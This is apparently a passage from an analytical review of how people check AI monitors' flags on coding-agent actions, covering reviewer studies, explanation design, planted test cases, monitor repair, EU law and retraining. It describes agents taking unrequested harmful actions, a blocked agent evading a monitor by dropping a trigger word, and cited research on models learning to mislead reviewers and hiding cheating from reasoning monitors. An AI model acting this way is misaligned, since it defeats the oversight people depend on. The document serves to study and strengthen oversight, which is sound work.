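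The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6% (95% interval 12% to 16%), compared with auto mode's 89%. The published counts also show how far the errors overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. If they had served as a backup and reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the share of dangerous commands blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

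Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but when Claude presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

The gap between people and auto mode may differ in real work. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they may have been careless, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Subtler dangers would probably be harder for both to catch. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate for either, and a tester who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%. But people reject only 3% of prompts in everyday use, so they probably reject few harmless ones.

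Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment in the post announcing auto mode as the default. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes an Anthropic employee who said before the data came out that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". A difference of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss because of Anthropic's interest, but an independent test that included harmless commands would be much more informative.

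The same post also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the first comparison because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### What changes when reviewers see a monitor's findings

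Unlike the testers, who had no reason to suspect any particular command, someone who reviews flags does have a reason, and this can make a large difference. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied reviewers at a company that generates short video ads from product pages. AI judges look for errors in each scene, such as an extra pocket on a pair of pants. Five in-house reviewers saw each finding with its evidence and had to accept or reject it. Two reviewers later went through 60 of the same ads with the findings hidden.

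A majority of reviewers marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes when the findings were on screen. Two reviewers who worked with the findings hidden marked it wrong in 26% on average. One of them had also reviewed with the findings visible two weeks earlier, and that reviewer's rate fell from 57% to 19%.

The reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about products. Those findings may have revealed real defects, or the reviewers may have accepted false ones. On a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labeled without seeing the judge's output, only 46% of the judge's flags were right. But the judge flagged 70% of the scenes in the reviewed ads and 47% in the labeled set, so the reviewed ads probably had more defects. If its miss and false-alarm rates were the same in both sets, roughly 83% of its flags on the reviewed ads would have been right, and accepting 75% would not be excessive.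 Nobody labeled those ads independently, so the study can't show how much of the acceptance was overreliance.

The reviewers didn't accept every flag, since they rejected 153 of the 187 about pronunciation. They were less reliable where the judge had raised nothing. On scenes that several people reviewed, 26 of the 29 product problems that the judge hadn't flagged were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 that it had flagged. The unflagged problems may have been subtler, or the reviewers may have looked less carefully without a flag.

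One reviewer also seemed to stay more attentive when shown the findings. With the findings hidden, this reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, and the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings shown, the rates on those ads were 61%, 50% and 59%. Reviews with findings took longer overall, with a median of 4.1 minutes per ad compared with 2.9 without.

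### What explanations do when the AI is wrong

Earlier research gave reasons to distrust explanations. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. Si and colleagues (2023) found that a language model's wrong explanations misled people who were checking factual claims. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not protect clinicians from the errors of a biased diagnostic model. The AI systems in these studies are now old, and studies from 2026 have more varied results.

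Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, took questions that GPT-5 mini was unsure about and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test questions, people alone were right 28.4% of the time, the model alone 37.7%, and people with the suggestions 38.3%. The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the 5.3-point gain could easily be chance. People therefore gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions, not by catching errors. The answers and explanations always appeared together, so it is unclear which of them had the effect.

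Explanations did help people catch errors in Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Eighty university students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They all saw ChatGPT-5's answers, of which six were right and four wrong, and most also saw something else:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
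|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, but they corrected only 47.5% of its errors. Each group had only 20 people, so that figure represents 38 corrections in 80 chances. The researchers report the same test statistic for error correction and for overall accuracy. One of the two is probably a copying error, so it is uncertain whether the difference in corrections is statistically significant. The difference in overall accuracy is better supported because separate comparisons between the groups confirm it.

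The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles where people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Students who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its errors, the lowest share of any group, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, the highest. With 20 people per group, these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.055), and the probabilities came from a different AI system.

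In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims to check, along with an AI's verdict on each. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research, and could open two source documents in the same window. They used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when an explanation justified the verdict, 32.1% when it described the AI's uncertainty and 35.5% with no explanation. These differences were not significant. Explanations did reduce the share of people who opened every document, from 83% in the group without explanations to 55% and 57% in the two groups with them.

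All the participants had the documents, so the study can't show what the documents contributed. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared evidence with explanations. Participants checked answers that an AI had extracted from news articles about conservation, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages most relevant to the answer, and the third had a language model's explanation. Passages and explanations both saved time. People with passages judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with explanations were less likely to detect errors.

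Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. Their result is particularly relevant to monitors that decide first and explain afterwards, because these also have to justify verdicts that may be wrong.

### Why readers accept wrong explanations

Readers can mistake fluent writing for good judgment. In another of their puzzle studies, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer on their own, then showed them the AI's answer and finally an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the students saw the answer, but the explanation didn't improve it further (48.8%). The explanation did raise their confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a scale of 1 to 5, after it had started at 3.66. Some participants in the fact-checking study found unnamed sources more believable if they contained statistics.

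People who know the field can be misled by surface features too. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) asked seven computer science graduate students to read a model's reasoning about harmful requests and predict whether it would refuse. The students did worse than a simple probe on the model's activations. Those who had studied 100 labeled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had learned to rely on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. An operator who trains reviewers on past cases should therefore test them on new ones.

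A verdict can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Xu and colleagues found that participants favored the AI's first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right. Cohen and colleagues found that when a student's initial answer differed from the AI's, students least sure of their answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, while those most sure switched 36% of the time. Reviewers who haven't formed their own view are probably the easiest to sway.

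Even a careful reviewer may skip a check because it takes too long. Suppose a reviewer thinks 1 in 20 flags is wrong, and that catching a wrong one saves the user 60 minutes. A check that always finds the error then saves 3 minutes on average, so a 2-minute check seems worthwhile but a 10-minute check doesn't. If a persuasive explanation makes the reviewer think only 1 in 60 such flags is wrong, the average saving falls to 1 minute, and even the 2-minute check no longer seems worthwhile.

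### Do explanations help only when they make checking cheap?

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer, and that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking the answer easier than working it out from scratch. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes a related argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either would alone, because they don't help people verify the answer.

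Several of the newer results fit this account. A student can check an explanation of a logic question against the text, step by step, which is easier than solving the question. To check a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, the student has to turn the words back into shapes and nearly solve the puzzle again. In the study by Irons and colleagues, retrieved passages made checking faster, while explanations saved time but gave people less to check against. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped most when they made verification easier, for instance by narrowing a long text to one hypothesis.

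People also check more when it takes less effort. In the fact-checking study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which the AI linked to outside sources and only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links.

Even when a check is quick, people can miss a problem if they don't expect to find one. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command that took seconds to read, perhaps because the prompts before it had been harmless.

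An explanation can also help without being easy to check. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied people deciding whether a person or an AI had written a short text. The explanations gave hints about what to look for but no verdict. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions and trained a small model to predict what people would decide after reading a text and its hints. They then trained a language model to write hints that, according to this predictor, would lead people to the right answer.

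In a test with 1,277 new participants, accuracy was 50.2% with no hints, 63.8% with the new hints, and between 51% and 55% with hints from other methods, including training on the hints people preferred. The same approach raised accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7% when people guessed a US politician's party from a speech.

Readers can't easily check whether a phrase like "pumped but pretty nervous too" is typical of AI writing, so easier checking can't explain this improvement. The hints may have helped partly because readers treated them as verdicts. For AI-written texts, 81% of the new hints pointed toward AI authorship, compared with less than 40% for the other methods. If readers simply followed the hints, one that pointed toward the wrong answer would mislead them just as easily.

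The account is therefore too strong if it means that explanations help only by making checking easier. It is also hard to test with these studies, because none varied the effort of checking by itself. Cohen and colleagues point out that their logic and puzzle studies differed in AI model and explanation quality as well as task.

A sensible rule for operators is to have explanations state specific facts that reviewers can check. With a link to the branch's status, a reviewer can check "This command deletes a colleague's unmerged branch" in seconds. "This is a risky operation on shared resources" gives the reviewer nothing specific to look up.

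### Designing the review screen

Reviewers should see the evidence before the monitor's verdict. In the branch example, the screen would first show the user's request, the command, and the branches the command would delete, along with each branch's owner and merge status. The monitor's verdict and explanation would appear below or after a click. Irons and colleagues provide the best support for this, although they compared evidence with explanations and didn't test the order. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), argues more broadly that experts should verify AI outputs instead of relying on explanations produced afterwards.

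Someone has to build the tools that collect this evidence, and the evidence they select can omit something important. For complex questions, Irons and colleagues suggest directing people to the full source. For commands, the most useful evidence is probably their effects. Wu and colleagues describe YoloFS, which lets an agent work on a staging copy of the files so that a person can review the accumulated changes before they become permanent. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a 2026 study of developers who use coding agents, hypothesizes that previews of an action's effects lead to better decisions, not just more confidence.

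Reviewers can also record their own judgment before seeing the monitor's. This protects them from anchoring on the verdict, much as Anthropic protects its classifier by withholding the agent's prose. The evidence that this improves decisions is mixed. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, techniques that make people think first reduce overreliance but don't make them better at judging when to rely on the AI. People may also resent the extra work. In a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Shu and colleagues, users gave the most beneficial design the worst ratings.

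Asking reviewers to judge first helps little if they can't see the problem unaided. In the video-ad study, reviewers without the AI's findings marked less than half as many scenes. A reasonable compromise is to require an independent judgment on a random sample of flags and on cases with serious consequences, such as suspensions. The sample also lets the operator measure how often the monitor's verdict changes reviewers' minds.

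When the monitor's explanation is more assertive than its record justifies, the screen should replace that wording with the measured rate at which similar flags were correct. Instead of "will clearly destroy a teammate's work", a reviewer might read that 17 of the last 100 flags of this kind were correct. The operator has to label enough past flags to calculate this rate, and update it when the monitor or the traffic changes.

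Confidence scores influence people even when they are uninformative. Warren and colleagues balanced their claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. Participants used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. In the logic study, the AI often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw the probabilities were no more accurate than those who saw only the answer. Operators should not show reviewers a monitor's confidence score unless they have calibrated it.

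Even a calibrated number may not show which verdicts are wrong. On the three sets of deception-detection questions that Xu and colleagues used, GPT-5 mini's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A low number could also lead reviewers to dismiss flags without reading them, so the operator should measure whether reviewers start releasing more harmful commands.

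Reviewers should also see the strongest innocent interpretation next to the monitor's charge. In version C, that interpretation would be that the pattern matches only the user's own merged branches, so nothing would be lost. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) proposes testing a similar format with people who report illegal content online. The hypothesis is that people will accept fewer AI errors when they see arguments for and against than when they see a recommendation with an explanation.

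The closest experimental evidence comes from content moderation. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) had 232 people judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw a verdict from one group of annotators, and answers were scored against the majority view of all the annotators. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with only that verdict, and 60.9% when a model also listed features of the conversation that were not reflected in the verdict. When a strong model gave a direct prediction instead of the features, they were right 48.2% of the time, so the benefit came from the missing information and not from a second opinion. The listed features could support either a toxic or a non-toxic judgment, so the study doesn't directly test how an innocent reading affects reviewers.

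A language model can write an innocent explanation for almost any command, including a harmful one. Reading that explanation takes time, and a persuasive one could lead a reviewer to release a harmful command. The innocent and incriminating explanations should therefore both cite the record, and the screen should vary which one comes first, because people tend to favor the first suggestion.

None of these features will help much if reviewers have too many cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers' attention is finite, so a monitor that sends them more actions can end up less safe than one that sends fewer. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this argument, although the company doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who met the prompt late may have differed from those who met it early. Sending fewer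 actions also carries a risk, because any harmful ones the monitor doesn't send will go through.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

The studies disagree enough that an operator has to test its own reviewers and its own screen. One way is to mix flags with known answers into their normal work. Suppose the operator plants 200:

- 100 wrong verdicts with persuasive reasons, like version C of the branch example, where the monitor blocks a harmless command and describes a plausible danger
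- 100 right verdicts with wrong reasons, like version A, where it blocks a harmful command because of an imaginary database

Reviewers decide whether each block should stand and whether the stated reason is true. Two teams might get these results:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks overturned, out of 100 | 30 | 80 |
| Right blocks upheld, out of 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Right blocks upheld and wrong reason identified, out of 100 | 9 | 30 |
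| Correct decisions about the block, out of 200 | 120 | 120 |

Both teams decide correctly 60% of the time, but they need different kinds of help. Team 1 accepts most of what the monitor writes, so it leaves 70 harmless commands blocked. Easier access to the evidence would probably help. Team 2 is skeptical, but it often takes an error in the monitor's explanation as proof that the alarm was false, and it releases 60 harmful commands. Telling this team to question the monitor more would make its decisions worse. It needs to learn to judge each command by what it would do, even when the explanation is wrong.

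When the monitor's verdict is right, reviewers need to be scored on how they judge its reason as well as its decision. Team 1 upheld 90 of the 100 correct blocks, but a team could uphold all 100 without opening the record. In 81 of those 90 cases, Team 1 didn't notice that the monitor's reason was wrong. Anyone who later used those explanations to repair the monitor would be working from false information.

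The operator also has to plant some correct verdicts with correct explanations. Otherwise a reviewer could score well by objecting to every explanation. The planted cases should be a small share of the total, since people search harder when they expect many errors. They should appear early and late in a shift to show whether attention fades. Reviewers should know that planted cases exist but not which ones, and their answers on these cases should not affect any real command or account.

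With 100 cases in each half, the test can detect large differences. Team 1's 30% has a 95% interval of about 22% to 40%, if the cases are independent. If a new screen raised it to 45% on another 100 cases, the interval for the improvement would be about 2 to 28 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a smaller improvement. The test is much too small to rank individuals. If ten reviewers shared the cases equally, each would see ten wrong verdicts, and the true rate for someone who overturned three could be anywhere from 11% to 60%.

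## Correcting errors after a flag: appeals, repairs and retraining

When a reviewer finds an error in a flag, the operator has to correct the case and then repair the monitor. The right repair depends on whether the verdict, the explanation or both were wrong, so the reviewer should label each separately.

A single "correct or incorrect" button doesn't work for version A of the branch example, where the monitor rightly blocked the deletion but cited a production database that didn't exist. Clicking "correct" records the false claim as an approved explanation, while clicking "incorrect" may later train the monitor to allow the deletion.

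| | Verdict | Explanation | Correcting the case | Repairing the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Right | Ungrounded | Keep the block, replace the explanation and tell whoever acted on it | Require evidence for each claim |
| Version B | Right | Grounded but unfaithful | Keep the block | Find what triggered it and remove that influence |
| Version C | Wrong | Ungrounded | Release the command and withdraw the explanation | Change the threshold, the policy or the information the monitor receives |

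### Repairs for each kind of error

In version C, the monitor blocked a harmless deletion. The operator should release the command, tell the user that the block was a mistake, and delete the claim that the user nearly destroyed a teammate's work. To find the cause, the operator can rerun the monitor with the list of branches and their merge status. If the monitor now allows the command, it lacked information the first time. If two reviewers with all the facts disagree about the right verdict, the policy text is unclear.

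The threshold is the likely cause of a mistaken flag only if many harmless commands score just above it. An operator shouldn't raise it in response to one appeal, since a higher threshold will also let more harmful commands through.

After a miss, the operator should first try to recover the lost work, perhaps from the colleague's own copy of the repository, and then look for similar commands that the monitor passed. If the monitor never received the action, as happened with the file edits in the study by Ji and colleagues, a new threshold won't help, and the operator has to extend the monitor's coverage.

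In version A, the block should stay, but the operator has to find everyone who acted on the false explanation and give them the corrected reason. The agent may have changed its plan, and an engineer may have written a rule to protect databases. The operator should also start checking each claim in the monitor's explanations against the record.

In version B, the case itself needs no correction, but the operator has to rerun the monitor on altered commands to find the hidden trigger. If only one of 16 details matters, changing half of the remaining possibilities at a time will find it in four rounds. After the repair, the block should depend on the colleague's branch and no longer on the word "force". The operator should also search past traffic for deletions without that word, because the monitor probably let some harmful ones through.

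Writing down a reason before reading the monitor's may help in appeals as well. In the experiment in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, 450 people reported illegal posts, some with an AI's help. When the AI suggested one legal category and gave a rationale, people wrote reasons that were no better, and sometimes worse, than those of people without help. People who saw arguments for and against several categories chose more accurately when the AI was wrong, as the researchers had expected.

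### A true reason can still be useless advice

A wrong reason can lead a developer to repair the wrong line of code, or a blocked agent to retry the same deletion. Even a true reason can mislead if there are others. Arunkumar V measured how often this happens using the seven rule systems, which cover software permissions, food assistance, public housing and student aid. A program listed every reason for each of 420 denied requests. Half had one reason and half had several, although fixing what the person was asking for removed some of the reasons. Twenty language models received the rules, the request and the decision, and had to explain the denial in two to four sentences. The larger models explained only the denials with several reasons.

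The study's measure, recourse validity, is whether changing the facts an explanation cites could get the same request approved. Let x be the facts of the case and C the cited facts, leaving out what the person is asking for. The explanation passes if

there is a case y that the rules approve, where y matches x on every fact outside C

The family has too many assets for public housing and already has a suitable home of their own. An explanation that cites both facts passes, but one that cites only the assets fails.

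On denials with several reasons, the five frontier models passed 92% to 99% of the time and the 11 smallest models 23% to 70%. The pass rate fell as the number of reasons rose:

| Reasons for the denial | Small models | Small models told to name every rule | Four open models with extended reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
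| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The truth of an explanation barely predicted whether it would help. Of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% would have left the person denied even if they had acted on it. When AI judges were asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations one of the top two ratings, so their ratings also did little to separate useful explanations from useless ones. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna separated the two with an AUROC of 0.97. Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67, so an operator has to test a judge before relying on it.

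Telling the models to name every rule raised pass rates by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had started below 90%. It also made explanations longer and, in most of the small models, increased the share of irrelevant facts. Asking three models to state exactly what the person should change made almost no difference. Giving those three the program's full list of reasons worked best, with an average pass rate of 95%.

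These pass rates overstate how useful the advice is, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would get the request approved, even if the explanation doesn't include that change. When the three models had to produce specific recommendations, following them exactly got the request approved only 17% to 21% of the time.

The study also relied on a language model to list the cited facts. This probably matters little, because a person who checked 200 explanations agreed with the model on 95% of them. A bigger limitation for monitoring is that all seven systems follow exact rules, while a monitor built on a language model may block a command that satisfies every written rule. The operator of such a monitor can test the advice directly by making the recommended change and running the monitor again.

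### What to tell a blocked agent

Arunkumar V also tested a simulated gateway that blocks an AI agent's actions. When there were several reasons for a block, 22% to 51% of the explanations from six models would have left the agent blocked even if it changed everything they cited.

In another test, six small language models played the person whose request had failed and chose which facts to change. They addressed every reason for the failure in only 1% to 4% of trials when given one correct reason, and in 11% to 96%, depending on the model, when given all the reasons. Arunkumar V warns that this isn't evidence about how people read explanations. The results are better evidence about agents, which are also language models, although larger models might look for further reasons on their own.

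An agent should therefore usually get every reason that applies under the policy. But telling it what triggered the block can be dangerous. If the monitor in version B reported that the word "force" caused the block, the agent could drop the word and still delete the colleague's branch. The agent should learn that the branch is unmerged and belongs to someone else, while the operator needs to know that "force" triggered the block.

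A full list of reasons can also help an attacker probe the policy, as Arunkumar V acknowledges. If the operator suspects that an agent is trying to evade the monitor, a plain refusal and a referral to a person may be safer.

### What EU law requires

EU law treats wrong decisions and inadequate explanations separately:

| Law | Duties about the decision | Duties about the explanation | When they apply |
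|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Article 20: handle complaints and reverse wrong decisions | Article 17: give a statement of reasons | Since February 2024 |
| AI Act | Articles 14 and 15: human oversight and accuracy | Article 86: explain individual decisions | Articles 14 and 15 from December 2027 or August 2028; Article 86 since August 2026, with a complication |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Article 22: let people contest certain automated decisions | Article 15: explain the logic of those decisions | Since May 2018 |

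The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers services that host users' content, such as social networks. When a service removes a post or suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms, Article 17 requires it to tell the user why. Article 20 requires online platforms, except most small ones, to accept complaints for at least six months. Platforms covered by the article must promptly reverse decisions that a complaint shows to be wrong, and can't rely only on automated systems to decide complaints.

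A user whose post was illegal probably can't get it restored under Article 20 just because the platform gave the wrong reason, though the platform may still have broken Article 17.

The AI Act's main duties cover "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy. The marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that legislators postponed both articles until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Annex III includes systems that detect cheating in exams and systems that monitor employees' behavior, but it doesn't specifically list monitors for coding agents.

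Article 86 covers most Annex III systems. It gives people a right to an explanation when an organization uses such a system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. The amendment didn't postpone this article, which has applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

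### Does the law require faithful explanations?

The strongest basis for such a duty is the EU Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had weighted certain data about her equally. Yet the score it disclosed indicated very good credit, so the explanation couldn't account for the refusal.

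The court held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one the applicant had been told about, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the real result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be. Tests of an explanation's faithfulness measure the same thing.

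The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible story written after the decision. But the right covers only decisions that use personal data, are made without meaningful human involvement and have legal or similarly significant effects. A blocked command would rarely qualify, though an automatic account suspension might. It is also unclear what an operator must do when nobody knows why a language model reached its verdict. A court might accept an accurate general description of the monitor, even though it would not reveal that the word "force" influenced the verdict.

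People also need a way to check the explanation. An expert in the Austrian proceedings recommended giving the woman a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The Court of Justice of the EU instead required companies to submit material they consider protected, such as trade secrets or other people's data, to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

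The law could also change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, separate amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026.

The Digital Services Act comes close to requiring faithfulness too. A statement of reasons must include the facts and circumstances "relied on in taking the decision". The German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argues in a complaint against Facebook, *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), that this means the factual background that led to the decision. The European Commission paraphrases the duty more loosely in its *General FAQ*, as the facts and circumstances "around which" the platform decided. A grounded but unfaithful explanation might satisfy only the looser wording.

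Human review makes it harder to say why an action was blocked. If the word "force" triggers a flag but a reviewer confirms the block because of a colleague's branch, the branch is arguably the real reason for the final decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act is weaker. It requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer could probably meet this duty without knowing why the system produced its output. None of the three laws specifies a test for whether an explanation is faithful.

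### Retraining on corrected verdicts

Corrected labels can improve a monitor's verdicts, but labels from successful appeals are biased. In the earlier example of one million actions, the monitor raised 3,996 false alarms and 830 correct flags. If users successfully appealed a fifth of the false alarms, the operator would gain about 800 new examples, all labeled acceptable. A monitor trained only on these would learn to flag less and would probably miss more. The operator should also include confirmed flags and misses found by sampling the actions that the monitor passed.

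Language models can help relabel old cases, but a model's errors may all be in the same direction. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which some models, such as Flan-T5, labeled too few messages as abusive, while others that had gone through safety training with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, labeled too many. These are old models, but an operator should still compare a newer model's labels with human labels before training on them.

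A monitor can also reinforce its own mistakes if its verdicts become its training labels. Article 15 of the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce such feedback loops. The operator should keep some corrected cases out of training and use them to test the retrained monitor.

### Rewarding explanations

Training a monitor on which explanations reviewers approve is riskier, because a persuasive explanation can win approval for a wrong verdict. Wen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They rewarded models for human approval during training, then had people with limited time judge the models' answers to reading questions and the programs the models wrote. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose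 by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs.

Penalizing bad explanations can also backfire. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a coding agent with a penalty whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the agent kept cheating but stopped revealing it in the reasoning.

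Using an AI judge to assign rewards is no safer if the judge is asked the wrong question. The judges in Arunkumar V's study approved most explanations as correct, including many that would have left the person denied. Training a monitor on those ratings would do little to make its explanations more useful.

The opposing view is that it is safe to reward explanations if the reward depends on whether the reviewer reaches the right decision. A persuasive defense of a wrong verdict would then lose reward. Work by Shu and colleagues supports this view, since hints trained to produce right decisions raised people's accuracy far more than hints trained on what people preferred.

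Whether this works depends on how often the monitor is right. Suppose reviewers uphold 95% of all flags, right or wrong, when they read a persuasive explanation. With an explanation that lays out the evidence, they uphold 90% of the right flags and 40% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 flags, of which 800 are right, the results would be:

| | Persuasive | Evidence-based |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags upheld, out of 800 | 760 | 720 |
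| Wrong flags upheld, out of 200 | 190 | 80 |
| Total upheld | 950 | 800 |
| Correct decisions | 770 | 840 |

Rewarding the monitor for approval favors persuasive explanations, but rewarding it for correct decisions favors evidence-based ones unless more than about 92% of its flags are right. If 950 of the 1,000 flags were right, for example, persuasive explanations would lead to 905 correct decisions and evidence-based ones to 885, so even a reward for correct decisions would teach the monitor to persuade. The operator can avoid this by training on equal numbers of right and wrong flags. With 500 of each, evidence-based explanations would lead to 750 correct decisions and persuasive ones to 500.

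This method also needs cases where the operator has independently established the right answer. If the "right" decision is whatever earlier reviewers chose after reading the monitor's explanations, the reward will again favor persuasion.

Rewarding correct decisions still wouldn't make explanations faithful. Version B's explanation would earn full reward, because the colleague's branch is a good reason to uphold the block. An operator who trains on reviewers' decisions therefore has to keep testing faithfulness separately.
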